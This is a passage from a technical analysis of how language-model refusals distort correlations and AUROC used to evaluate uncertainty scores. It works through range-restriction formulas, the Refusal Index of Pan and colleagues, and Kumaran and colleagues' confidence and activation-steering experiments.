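The derivation assumes that factuality depends linearly on uncertainty u with slope b, that the errors have the same variance σ² at every level of u, and that the model refuses questions based on u alone. Let S_u and S_f be the standard deviations of uncertainty and factuality over all questions. The correlation is then r = bS_u/S_f, and the error variance is σ² = S_f²(1 − r²).

Now suppose refusals shrink the standard deviation of uncertainty from S_u to kS_u. The slope b and the error variance σ² stay the same, because refusals depend only on u. Among the attempted answers, the variance of factuality becomes

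b²k²S_u² + σ² = S_f²(1 − r² + r²k²)

and the correlation becomes

r′ = b · kS_u / [S_f √(1 − r² + r²k²)] = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

With r = −0.85 and k = 0.5, the numerator is −0.425, the denominator is about 0.677, and r′ is −0.63. A given rise in uncertainty still predicts the same fall in factuality, with errors of the same size. The correlation is weaker because the remaining answers differ less in uncertainty, so the errors account for a larger share of the variation in factuality.

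If uncertainty is normally distributed and the model refuses the most uncertain questions first, it has to refuse nearly three quarters of all questions to halve the standard deviation (k = 0.5). Claude-3-haiku refused about that share of questions on SimpleQA, but GPT-4 refused only about a tenth of the biographies in the LUQ study. Refusing the most uncertain tenth gives k = 0.84, which would weaken a correlation of −0.85 only to −0.81.

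The formula can also be run backwards to estimate the correlation over all questions:

r = r′K / √(1 − r′² + r′²K²), where K = 1/k

With a k of 0.84, GPT-4's correlation of −0.60 becomes −0.66, still weaker than the −0.71 that Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-3.5. But uncertainty may not follow a bell curve. The refused questions were about obscure people, and they might have formed a separate cluster with much higher uncertainty. Suppose the attempted answers had a mean uncertainty of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and the refused tenth would have had a mean of 0.60 and the same standard deviation. Then k is 0.65 and the estimate is −0.76, stronger than for GPT-3.5. Range restriction could therefore explain all or only part of GPT-4's apparent disadvantage, depending on how uncertain GPT-4 would have been about the people it declined to describe.

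That quantity is usually missing. A university knows the test scores of the applicants it rejected, so it can calculate k, but an evaluator who samples a refused question again mostly gets more refusals. The factuality and uncertainty of the answer therefore remain unknown, and the evaluator has to guess k to make the correction.

The other assumptions are also doubtful here. For answers graded right or wrong, the variance at a given level of uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right. It is 0.25 when p is 50% but under 0.05 when p is 95%, so the errors can't have equal variance. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, explain that the correction tends to overstate the full correlation if the retained group has less scatter than the rest, and to understate it if the line is flatter in the retained group.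 Both conditions are likely for a model whose attempted answers are nearly all correct, since factuality can't rise above 100%. In simulations that Dunbar and Linn describe, the flatter line usually had the larger effect, so the corrected values were too low.

The correction formula can hold even when a curved relationship and uneven scatter violate its assumptions, as Gross (1982) shows in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*. *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range* found that corrected correlations were always more accurate than uncorrected ones when the true correlation was between 0.60 and 0.80, but no more accurate when it was between 0.10 and 0.25. Correction also makes the estimate less precise. In an example from Dunbar and Linn with 100 cases and k = 0.5, correcting a correlation from 0.277 to 0.5 raises its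 standard error from 0.092 to 0.135. It would take about 117 more cases to regain the lost precision.

### Selection on a variable the evaluator does not see

A language model doesn't normally have access to the score that a researcher computes for it. If it refuses because of doubt, its refusals depend on some internal quantity z that is correlated with the score. Hunter and colleagues call selection on a related variable like this indirect range restriction, and consider it the most common kind. Psychologists often applied the correction for direct restriction anyway, which gives estimates that are too low. Hunter and colleagues estimate that this led earlier reviews to understate the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

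In a simulated example from Dunbar and Linn, the true correlation between a test and a measure of performance is 0.60, but selection depends on a third variable that has a correlation of 0.90 with the test. In the selected half, the correlation between test and performance is 0.414. The direct correction raises it only to 0.540. A correction that uses the third variable gives 0.590, but an evaluator can use it only if they have measured that variable.

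Let a be the correlation of the hidden doubt z with uncertainty, and c its correlation with factuality. If refusals shrink the standard deviation of z to a fraction k_z of its original value, and uncertainty and factuality both depend on z linearly with even scatter, the correlation among attempted answers is

r′ = (r − gac) / √[(1 − ga²)(1 − gc²)], where g = 1 − k_z²

The direct formula is the special case in which z is the uncertainty score itself. The sign of the product ac matters most. The table shows what happens when z follows a bell curve and the model refuses the 30% of questions with the highest z.

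| Doubt and uncertainty (a) | Doubt and factuality (c) | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.50 | −0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.20 | +0.06 |

The first row is the ordinary case, where the model refuses questions that would have had high uncertainty and low factuality. In the second row, the model's doubt is related to how much its answers vary but not to whether they are right. Refusals then remove variation in the score that didn't help predict errors, so the correlation gets stronger. The third row could describe a model that tends to refuse medical questions, on which its samples vary a lot although its answers would have been better than average. Refusing those questions removes cases that weaken the correlation. In the last row, a weak but genuine correlation changes sign.

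Even selection on the score itself can strengthen a correlation. *The occurrence of an increase in correlation with explicit selection* (McGuire, 1986) uses a small dataset to show that this happens when scores vary more in the selected group than in the full group. A model could cause this by refusing questions of middling uncertainty while answering both those it knows and those it knows too little about to recognize that it doesn't know the answer. With r = −0.50 and k = 1.2, the correlation among attempted answers is −0.57.

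Hidden selection also distorts comparisons between two predictors. Dunbar and Linn consider a population in which one predictor correlates at 0.50 with the outcome and another at 0.45, and selection depends on the better one. When the top 70% remain, the correlations are 0.38 and 0.37. When half remain, they are 0.33 and 0.35, so the worse predictor appears better.

Refusals can also reverse the ranking of stated confidence and external scores. If a model refuses because of the same doubt it reports in its stated confidence, refusals narrow the range of stated confidence more than that of sampling consistency. Sampling consistency might then predict errors better on the attempted answers, even if stated confidence would have done better over all questions. This result would still be useful to someone who sees only the attempted answers, but it wouldn't show that the model is bad at judging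 its own knowledge.

A model might combine several signals when it decides whether to refuse. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulate a medical school that adds an entrance test score to a school grade and admits the top 20% of applicants. The two measures are unrelated among applicants but have a correlation of −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone with a low value on one needed a high value on the other to be admitted. The correlation between the test and later success falls from 0.57 to 0.37. Similarly, if a model answers questions about obscure people only when one candidate answer clearly stands out, its answers about them will be unusually consistent for hard questions. Consistency will then be a poorer guide to which answers are right.

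### Spearman correlation and AUROC

Using a rank correlation doesn't avoid the problem, because the missing answers have no ranks. Suppose eight biographies, listed from least to most uncertain, have factuality scores of 90%, 80%, 95%, 85%, 55%, 45%, 60% and 50%. Their Spearman correlation is −0.76. If the model refuses the last four, the correlation among the first four is 0. The uncertainty score separates the more factual half from the less factual half but doesn't order the biographies within either half, so the correlation disappears when only one half remains.

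One advantage of AUROC over the Pearson correlation is that it would stay the same on average if a model refused a random selection of the questions it would have got wrong, because AUROC always compares one right answer with one wrong answer. A Pearson correlation with right/wrong grades would usually change, because it also depends on the proportion of answers that are right (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016, *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*).

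Refusals driven by doubt don't remove wrong answers at random. Suppose a model gets 60 answers right and 40 wrong. Twenty of the wrong answers have higher uncertainty than every right answer. The other 20 each have a 60% chance of having higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right answer. The AUROC is 0.80. If the model learns to refuse the questions that produced those first 20 wrong answers, the AUROC falls to 0.60, even though the remaining answers keep the same scores.

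### Penalised scores

Penalised scores, which give each refused question a factuality of 0 and an uncertainty of 1, push the correlation in the opposite direction. To see by how much, suppose a model answers 90% of the questions, and its answers have a mean factuality of 0.81 (standard deviation 0.12) and a mean uncertainty of 0.21 (standard deviation 0.10). The means match GPT-4's in the LUQ study, while the standard deviations are assumed.

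The covariance of the whole sample has one part from variation among the attempted answers and another from the gap between attempted and refused questions. If p is the share attempted and r′ is the correlation among attempted answers, then

covariance = p · r′ · s_f · s_u + p(1 − p)(0.81 − 0)(0.21 − 1)

The second part is 0.09 × 0.81 × (−0.79) = −0.0576, whatever the score can do. The variances have the same two parts:

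variance of factuality = 0.9 × 0.12² + 0.09 × 0.81² = 0.0720

variance of uncertainty = 0.9 × 0.10² + 0.09 × 0.79² = 0.0652

The product of the two standard deviations is 0.0685. If the score is useless on attempted answers, r′ is 0 and the penalised correlation is −0.0576/0.0685 = −0.84. If r′ is −0.60, the first part adds −0.0065 and the result is −0.94. A score that worked backwards, with an r′ of +0.60, would still give −0.75, and the worst possible score, with an r′ of +1, would give −0.68.

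A few refusals can create a noticeable correlation. If the model refused only 1% of the questions, a useless score would have a penalised correlation of −0.35. The refused questions lie so far from the others on both variables that a few of them can determine the slope.

AUROC behaves the same way if an evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers with maximum uncertainty. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 of every 100 questions right, got 26 wrong and left 52 unanswered. A score that assigned random numbers to the model's attempted answers would correctly rank half of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer. It would also correctly rank every pair of a right answer and a refusal, because refusals get maximum uncertainty. Its AUROC would be (26 × 0.5 + 52)/78, or 0.83, which is higher than the average Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy.

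*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) proves a related result about grading errors. Errors correlated with an uncertainty score bias its comparison with other scores, whereas independent errors add noise to its AUROC and can pull it towards 0.5 without favouring one score over another. The paper's main example of a correlated error involves answer length, which can affect both the score and the grade. Penalised scores build in such a link by design, since the refusal determines both values.

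More generally, statisticians advise against replacing missing data with single values. Pfaffel and colleagues explain that filling in every missing outcome with the average weakens correlations, while filling in values predicted by a regression line strengthens them, because those points have no scatter. They recommend multiple imputation, which creates several complete datasets with different plausible values and averages the results. In their simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, this was more accurate than Thorndike's formulas. But multiple imputation doesn't solve the evaluator's problem, because it requires the test score of every rejected applicant.

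### Refusals inside a sampling score

Assigning an uncertainty of 1 to refused questions is at least better than computing the score from the refusals as if they were answers. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), for example, groups ten samples by meaning and computes semantic entropy from each group's share of the samples. Ten refusals with the same meaning form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is −1 × log 1 = 0, the lowest possible value.

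Researchers normally read that value as certainty. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which proposes a different way to group answers, interprets low entropy as high confidence in a single answer. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with zero semantic entropy as "completely certain" and uses this to label training questions for a method that teaches models to be more factual. If none of six sampled answers is correct and the entropy is zero, the question is labelled as one where the model lacks the knowledge but answers consistently. A question would get this label whether the model repeated one false answer six times or said "I don't know" six times.

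Mixed samples are harder to interpret. Suppose six of ten samples are refusals and the other four give four different answers. If the refusals count as one group, the shares are 0.6 and four times 0.1, and the entropy is

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.31 + 0.92 = 1.23 nats

where nats are the units of entropy computed with natural logarithms. If the evaluator drops the refusals, four equally likely answers remain and the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The table extends the example to other numbers of refusals, with every actual answer different from the rest.

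| Refusals out of ten | Entropy, refusals as one group | Entropy, refusals dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 1.23 | 1.39 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | undefined |

In both columns, the score falls as the model refuses more often, even though its answers are all different. Dropping the refusals doesn't fix this, because the number of remaining answers limits how high the score can go. With nine refusals, only one answer is left, and there is no other answer to compare it with. The evaluator could keep sampling until there are ten answers, but that takes many samples for questions the model nearly always refuses and is impossible for those it always refuses.

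If six of ten samples are refusals and the other four all give the same answer, the entropy is 0.67 when refusals count as a group and 0 when they are excluded. The first figure reflects the split between refusing and answering, while the second measures only how much the answers vary. The result also depends on the classifier that groups the samples. If it puts "I don't know" and "I can't verify that" in different groups, ten refusals can produce high entropy purely because of their wording.

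Scores based on token probabilities may have a similar weakness. If training teaches a model to refuse in a stock phrase, the tokens of that phrase could be highly predictable, and the refusal would look like a confident answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) used one such score, the average uncertainty over each next token, to detect fabricated answers, with a pooled AUROC of 0.757 across four model families.

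These zeros can reverse a correlation. In the earlier example, the model attempted 90% of questions and the correlation among its answers was −0.60. If the refused 10% keep their face-value uncertainty of 0 and get a factuality of 0, the correlation over the whole sample is +0.29. With an uncertainty of 1 for the same refusals, it was −0.94. Both calculations use the same sampled answers, so readers can't interpret a published correlation without knowing how the evaluator handled refusals.

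### Leaving refusals out, penalising them or forcing an answer

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies classifiers (programs that sort inputs such as images into categories) that can decline to make a prediction. It treats refusals as missing data and distinguishes three ways to score such a program. An evaluator can average over the predictions the program made, apply a fixed penalty for each refusal, or estimate how well the program would have done if it had not been allowed to refuse. Evaluators can test an uncertainty score in the same three ways, and each measures something different.

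| Treatment of refused questions | Correlation in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | −0.60 | How well does the score rank the answers that users receive? |
| Penalise them | −0.94 | How well do refusals and the score together identify requests that don't get a good answer? |
| Force an answer | −0.76, if forced answers follow the same line | How well would the score work if the model had to answer everything? |

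Excluding refusals makes sense when a user can already see them and wants to know which of the remaining answers to check. The result gives little information about how the score would perform on a model that guesses instead of refusing. Excluding refusals can also make comparisons between models unfair, because each model's refusals determine which questions stay in its sample.

Penalising refusals suits a company that regards every unanswered request as a failure and wants to assess its system as a whole. The resulting number can't be credited to the external score, because the refusals may account for most of it. The fixed values are also hard to justify. Choe and colleagues, discussing the usual fixed penalty, say that deciding how to weigh refusals against errors is not trivial. Whether a refusal is as bad as a biography with no correct facts depends on what the user needed it for.

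Of the three methods, only forcing an answer can distinguish a poor uncertainty score from a restricted sample. In the example, suppose again that the refused questions would have had a mean uncertainty of 0.60. If the forced answers followed the same linear trend as the attempted ones, they would be 53% factual on average and the correlation over all questions would be −0.76. If they were only 40% factual, the correlation would be −0.82. If they were 81% factual, as good as the attempted answers, the refusals would have been needless and the correlation would be −0.39. An evaluator who leaves out refusals would see −0.60 in all three cases.

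Choe and colleagues give two conditions for estimating how well a program would have done on the inputs it refused, without forcing it to answer them. First, every input must have some chance of getting a prediction. If a program always refuses certain inputs, its hidden predictions on them could be arbitrarily bad and no statistical method could detect this. Second, for any given input, whether the program refuses must be unrelated to how good its prediction would have been. Choe and colleagues show that the second condition holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data, because the program can't see the correct label.

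A language model that refuses a question in six samples out of ten meets the first condition for that question, since four samples contain answers. The second condition is less likely to hold than for a classifier. In the framework of Choe and colleagues, each input has one fixed prediction, which the classifier either reveals or withholds. A language model can produce a different answer in each sample, and it might refuse when a particular attempt looks unconvincing. The four answers it gives could then be better than the six it withholds, even though the question is the same.

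For questions the model always refuses, the evaluator has to obtain answers in some other way. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a similar approach in a study of learner drivers. To measure how well a theory test predicts performance on the road, the researchers let people who had failed it take the practical test too, which gave them the full correlation. They then hid the practical results of those who had failed and checked whether a statistical correction could recover the full correlation. The correction performed well. An evaluator can similarly press a model to answer, although the pressure might change how it answers.

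## Experiments that obtain answers to refused questions

Two groups of researchers have obtained models' answers to SimpleQA questions that the models refused. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) let models refuse questions, then demanded answers to those they had refused. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) collected answers and confidence first, then offered the option to refuse. The results of both studies imply that models refused many questions they would have answered correctly.

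### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues measure how well a model's refusals track its errors. For each question i, let rᵢ be the probability that the model refuses and wᵢ the probability that its answer would be wrong. The Refusal Index (RI) is the Spearman correlation between the two:

RI = corr[rank(rᵢ), rank(wᵢ)]

The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong. It is 0 if refusals are unrelated to errors, and negative if the model tends to refuse questions it would get right. The index depends only on ranks, so a model can become more likely to refuse every question without changing its index.

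Estimating these probabilities directly would take many samples of each question. Pan and colleagues use at most two per question. In the first pass, the prompt allows refusals, and a grader marks each reply as right, wrong or refused. The second pass repeats only the refused questions, with a prompt that forbids refusing. The prompts in both passes include ten worked examples. One asks for the year of Anselm Kiefer's book *Rhine*. Its sample answer is "UNANSWERED" in the most cautious first-pass prompt and "1981" in the second-pass prompt.

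The evaluator then knows two things about every question: whether the model refused it, and whether its answer, forced or not, was wrong. To get from these yes-or-no facts to a correlation between probabilities, Pan and colleagues use a Gaussian copula. It assumes that each question has a hidden tendency to be refused, Z_R, and a hidden tendency to be answered wrongly, Z_W, and that after rescaling both follow a bell curve. The model refuses when Z_R is above a threshold τ_R and errs when Z_W is above a threshold τ_W. The overall refusal rate r and error rate μ determine the thresholds:

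τ_R = Φ⁻¹(1 − r), τ_W = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The only remaining unknown is ρ, the correlation between the two tendencies. The estimate is the value of ρ that makes the four observed counts most likely. A standard formula converts it to a Spearman correlation:

RI = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and refuses the other 500. It gets 150 of the first group wrong. When it is forced to answer the questions it refused, it gets 350 of them wrong.

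| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, then forced | 350 | 150 |
| Attempted | 150 | 350 |

The refusal rate and the error rate are both 0.5, so both thresholds are 0. For two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ, the chance that both are above 0 is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π. Here 350 of the 1,000 questions were both refused and wrong, so

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π = 0.35

which gives arcsin(ρ) = 0.2π and ρ = 0.59. The index is (6/π) arcsin(0.294), or 0.57. The ordinary correlation between the yes-or-no values would be only 0.40, because a yes or no doesn't show how close a question was to the threshold.

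The same model of hidden tendencies predicts what happens if a more cautious prompt makes the language model refuse 800 questions. If ρ stays at 0.59, the language model gets about 166 of the remaining 200 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 70% to 83%, but its number of right answers falls from 350 to 166. SimpleQA's F-score, which combines these two quantities, would fall from 0.47 to 0.28, even though the language model is as good as before at choosing which questions to refuse.

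### Results for 16 models

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, counting Qwen3-32B twice because they ran it with and without step-by-step reasoning. Besides SimpleQA, they used 2,000 questions generated from Wikipedia and three datasets whose questions come with a text that is misleading, is contradictory or lacks the answer.

Five of the models received four SimpleQA prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees, to test whether the Refusal Index stays constant as refusals increase. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.09 for the index and between 0.19 and 0.47 for the usual scores. The index's coefficient was between 0.03 and 0.09 for four of the models, but 0.23 for Gemma 3 12B. The published results for Gemma 3 12B contain an error, because they give an index of 0.25, which is outside its 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

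This stability is the best evidence for the bell-curve assumption. Pan and colleagues also report that the Gaussian copula fitted their data better on average than three alternatives, but that test is weak. Once the refusal and error rates are known, only one number in a table of four counts can still vary, so a curve with one adjustable parameter can match the table almost regardless of the true shape.

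They also compared the index with a reference that requires more computation. They asked each question 100 times, used the share of replies that were not refusals as a confidence score, and computed that score's AUROC. Across models, the correlation between this AUROC and the index was 85%, higher than for any of the usual scores. Because the reference is itself based on refusals, the agreement shows that two passes can replace 100 samples, but it is little evidence of whether the forced answers are realistic.

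The table gives SimpleQA results for eight of the models.

| Model | Refused | Right among attempted | Refusal Index (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 58% | 0.52 (0.45 to 0.60) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 37% | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.63) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50% | 32% | 0.42 (0.36 to 0.49) |
| Qwen3-235B | 36% | 59% | 0.33 (0.30 to 0.37) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 32% | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.36) |
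| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 36% | 0.28 (0.19 to 0.37) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 31% | 19% | 0.27 (0.19 to 0.34) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41% | 14% | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.20) |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-235B were about equally accurate on the questions they attempted, but Claude's refusals tracked its errors much better. GPT-4.1 mini refused five times as often as GPT-4.1 and had almost the same index. Even the highest index values are far from 1. Under the copula model, Claude Sonnet 4 would have answered roughly a fifth of its refused questions correctly. Qwen3-32B had an index of 0.34 both with and without reasoning.

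The index was only weakly related to accuracy. The share of SimpleQA questions a model got right explained about a quarter of the variation in its average index (R² = 0.235). In the SimpleQA results alone, the correlation across the 16 models was about −0.1. Neither figure is a clean test of whether models that know more refuse better, because the share of right answers counts refusals as failures. Claude Sonnet 4 got only 9% right by this measure, mostly because it refused so much. It would be fairer to compare accuracy when models are made to answer every question. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers many kinds of questions that a model should decline, likewise found that better accuracy didn't necessarily bring better refusals and that larger models did hardly any better on average.

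Pan and colleagues conclude that model family predicts the index better than size or accuracy does. The two Claude models had the two highest indices, and all the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models fell below the trend line for their accuracy. But most families had only two models in the test, and some pairs differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash had more than twice the index of Flash-Lite, and GLM-4.5 had twice the index of GLM-4.5-Air. Training probably affects the index, but the sample is too small to estimate how much.

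The index also ranks models less consistently than the usual scores. Pan and colleagues ranked models in eight settings (the four SimpleQA prompts and the four other datasets) and measured agreement between the rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.47 for the index and between 0.69 and 0.90 for the other scores. They argue that the other scores are consistent because of stable differences in accuracy and refusal rates. When they removed the effects of both, agreement was 0.49 for the index and fell to between 0.30 and 0.39 for the others. But when they removed only the effect of refusal rates, agreement for the index fell to 0.35, lower than for the F-score and accuracy on attempted answers. An evaluator can use the index to tell Claude Sonnet 4 from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but a difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence that two models differ.

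### Whether forced answers are realistic

The index depends on the assumption that a forced answer is what the model would have said if it hadn't refused. The pressure to answer could instead make the model careless. Some models also refuse again in the second pass, and the grading rule counts those replies as wrong. Pan and colleagues say that most models rarely do this, but a small number of cases can still affect the index. If 50 of the 150 right forced answers in the earlier example had instead been second refusals or careless mistakes, the number of questions both refused and wrong would have risen from 350 to 400, and the index from 0.57 to 0.70.

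Pan and colleagues checked whether changing the prompt changed accuracy. For questions that a model answered under two different prompts, the two answers were both right or both wrong more than 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence for models that are nearly always wrong. Gemma 3 12B got only 6% of its attempted answers right, and two unrelated sets of answers at that accuracy would match in this way 89% of the time. The check also can't cover questions that a model answers only when forced.

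The method requires a model that follows instructions both to refuse when unsure and to answer when told to. It also needs about 25% more questions than the usual scores to reach the same precision.

### Confidence measured before models could refuse

Kumaran and colleagues obtained answers without asking a model to reverse a refusal. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options, one of them correct. In the question about who won the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, for example, the wrong options were Linus Pauling, Kazuo Tanaka and "Golden Gate". In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options.

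This phase measured confidence in two ways. Token confidence is the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled using another 1,000 questions to match actual accuracy more closely. It is an external score, and high values mean low uncertainty. For stated confidence, the researchers showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

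The second phase repeated the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. The table shows the results for four models. The figures for refused questions are estimates. They assume that, on the questions a model attempted in the second phase, it got the same number right in both phases.

| Model | Right when forced to answer all | Refused | Right among attempted | Right among refused (estimate) |
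|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 50% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 66% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 59% |

For Gemma and Qwen, the accuracy on attempted questions comes from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers. The percentages in its text, 60.5% and 73.1%, don't match those counts.

Every model was more accurate on the questions it attempted, but the refused questions were not much harder. DeepSeek refused 820 questions and would have got around 540 of them right. GPT-4o's results imply a Refusal Index of about 0.15, near the bottom of the range that Pan and colleagues found. Multiple choice probably explains some of this, since a model can choose the right option by guessing or by ruling out wrong options such as "Golden Gate". The prompt may explain more, because it included a false warning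 that some questions might have no correct option, and the models were to decline if they saw no clearly correct answer. A model could therefore decline because it thought all four options were wrong, rather than because it didn't know the answer.

Format and wording can greatly change how often a model refuses. Llama 3.1 70B refused 84% of SimpleQA questions in the results from Pan and colleagues. It refused only 4% in the multiple-choice version, so Kumaran and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

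Their data also help show whether forced answers are realistic. With the fifth option available, the researchers could still see which of the four real options the model favoured. DeepSeek favoured the same option as in the first phase on 92% of the questions it attempted and 67% of those it refused. The gap was smaller for Qwen (90% and 77%) and Gemma (78% and 67%). So for about a quarter to a third of refused questions, the forced answer differed from the option the model favoured once it could refuse. A forced answer is one plausible answer to a refused question, and another attempt could easily give a different one when the model is least sure.

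### Which kind of confidence predicts refusals

GPT-4o was less likely to refuse when its token confidence in the first phase was high. An increase of 0.1 in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered the chance of a refusal by about 12 percentage points. Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with other possible explanations: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs, how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia, and the question's topic and wording. Confidence had a standardized effect about ten times as large as any of these did.

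Even so, confidence left most of the variation in refusals unexplained. Token confidence alone reached a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means no help in predicting refusals and 1 means perfect prediction. The paper reports that GPT-4o refuses half the time at 77% confidence, but the coefficients of its simplest regression give 56%, so that cut-off is uncertain.

Stated confidence was much worse than token confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted refusals about as well. All the refusal figures in the table include the other explanations as controls, and those controls alone reached between 0.03 and 0.08.

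| Model | AUROC for errors, token | AUROC for errors, stated | Fit to refusals, token | Fit to refusals, stated | Fit to refusals, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

In the most striking case, Gemma's stated confidence was hardly better than guessing at detecting errors, but it predicted refusals better than token confidence did. In all four models, stated confidence and token confidence each improved the prediction of refusals when added to the other, and the correlation between them was only 0.32 to 0.43. Refusals may therefore depend on a form of uncertainty that has little to do with whether the model's answer is right.

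The AUROC values in the table come from the 1,000 test questions. The paper reports much higher values for token confidence on the separate set used to rescale the probabilities, such as 0.90 for GPT-4o. A gap that large between two sets of 1,000 questions from the same source can't plausibly be due to chance, so the two figures may measure different things. The lower figure is the right one to compare with stated confidence, because both measures use the same answers in the test set.

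Kumaran and colleagues also examined Gemma's internal activations just before it answered in the first phase. These activations predicted later refusals well beyond what the two confidence measures together could explain, with an AUROC of 0.77 for the part they left unexplained. The researchers could not identify this extra information. It wasn't hidden knowledge of the right answer, because a classifier trained to detect correctness from the same activations did poorly and didn't improve the prediction of refusals.

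Other experiments give conflicting evidence about how much models know about their own abilities. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) used a game in which a model can answer a question or delegate it. For most of the models, earlier token probabilities or earlier correctness predicted the choice, even after controls for superficial features of the question. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could handle items from six benchmarks. The link between confidence and performance collapsed once they removed the items on which all the models agreed. Removing those items also narrows the range of difficulty, which would itself weaken the link somewhat, but the result suggests that much of a model's apparent self-knowledge is a sense of which questions are hard for models in general.

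The Refusal Index can't distinguish between these possibilities. A model that refuses questions that look obscure would get a good index if it also tends to be wrong about obscure things. The distinction matters less to an evaluator studying an external score, because the hard questions drop out of the sample either way.

### Steering confidence and setting a threshold

The first two phases show a correlation between confidence and refusal. In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes changes in refusal by altering Gemma's internal activations. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its best answer to declining and 25 on which it preferred them about equally. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They used the average difference in activations between the two groups as a direction, which they added to or subtracted from Gemma's activations on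 500 other questions.

Gemma refused about 28% of questions without this intervention, 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting, and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving away from declining and toward the real answers, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma refused at a given level of confidence.

The intervention clearly caused the change in refusals, but it is less clear whether it acted on confidence. The researchers chose the two groups of questions by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of declining, so the direction could partly represent an inclination to refuse. Choosing the groups by confidence in the first phase, when the model could not yet decline, would have better separated confidence from that inclination.

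Steering is a second way to get answers to refused questions, and it requires no instruction to answer. Between the two extreme settings, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. If accuracy on the questions it already answered didn't change, about 51% of the additional answers were right, which is close to the 50% estimated for Gemma's refused questions in the second phase. This agreement gives some support to using forced answers to estimate average accuracy, even though individual answers change.

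In the fourth phase, the researchers told each model to judge its confidence silently and answer only if that confidence was above a threshold, which they moved from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. All the models refused more as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, adding first-phase token confidence to the threshold as a predictor of refusals raised the fit from 0.105 to 0.241. But each 10-point increase in the threshold raised accuracy on the attempted questions by only about one percentage point.

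The models didn't strictly follow the instruction to answer only when their confidence was above a given threshold. When GPT-4o's token confidence was 80%, it was as likely to refuse as to answer at a threshold of about 46%, where it should nearly always have answered. Gemma almost never refused with the original prompt until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma refuse most at a threshold of 100%. Such an instruction therefore doesn't guarantee a particular accuracy, or even a similar refusal rate across models.

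This phase also shows that token confidence depends on when it is measured. Refusals had a correlation of −0.69 with token confidence from the first phase and 0.63 with the threshold. With token confidence measured after the threshold instruction, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. By then, the probabilities of the real answers already reflected the decision to refuse, since a model that is about to refuse assigns little probability to any answer. An external score computed while the model is free to refuse may therefore measure the refusal policy as well as uncertainty about the answer.

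### How refusals affect the test of an external score

Token confidence predicted which questions GPT-4o refused, so the refusals removed questions partly according to the score an evaluator would want to test. How much this weakens the score's correlation with accuracy also depends on how well the refusals predict which questions GPT-4o would answer incorrectly.

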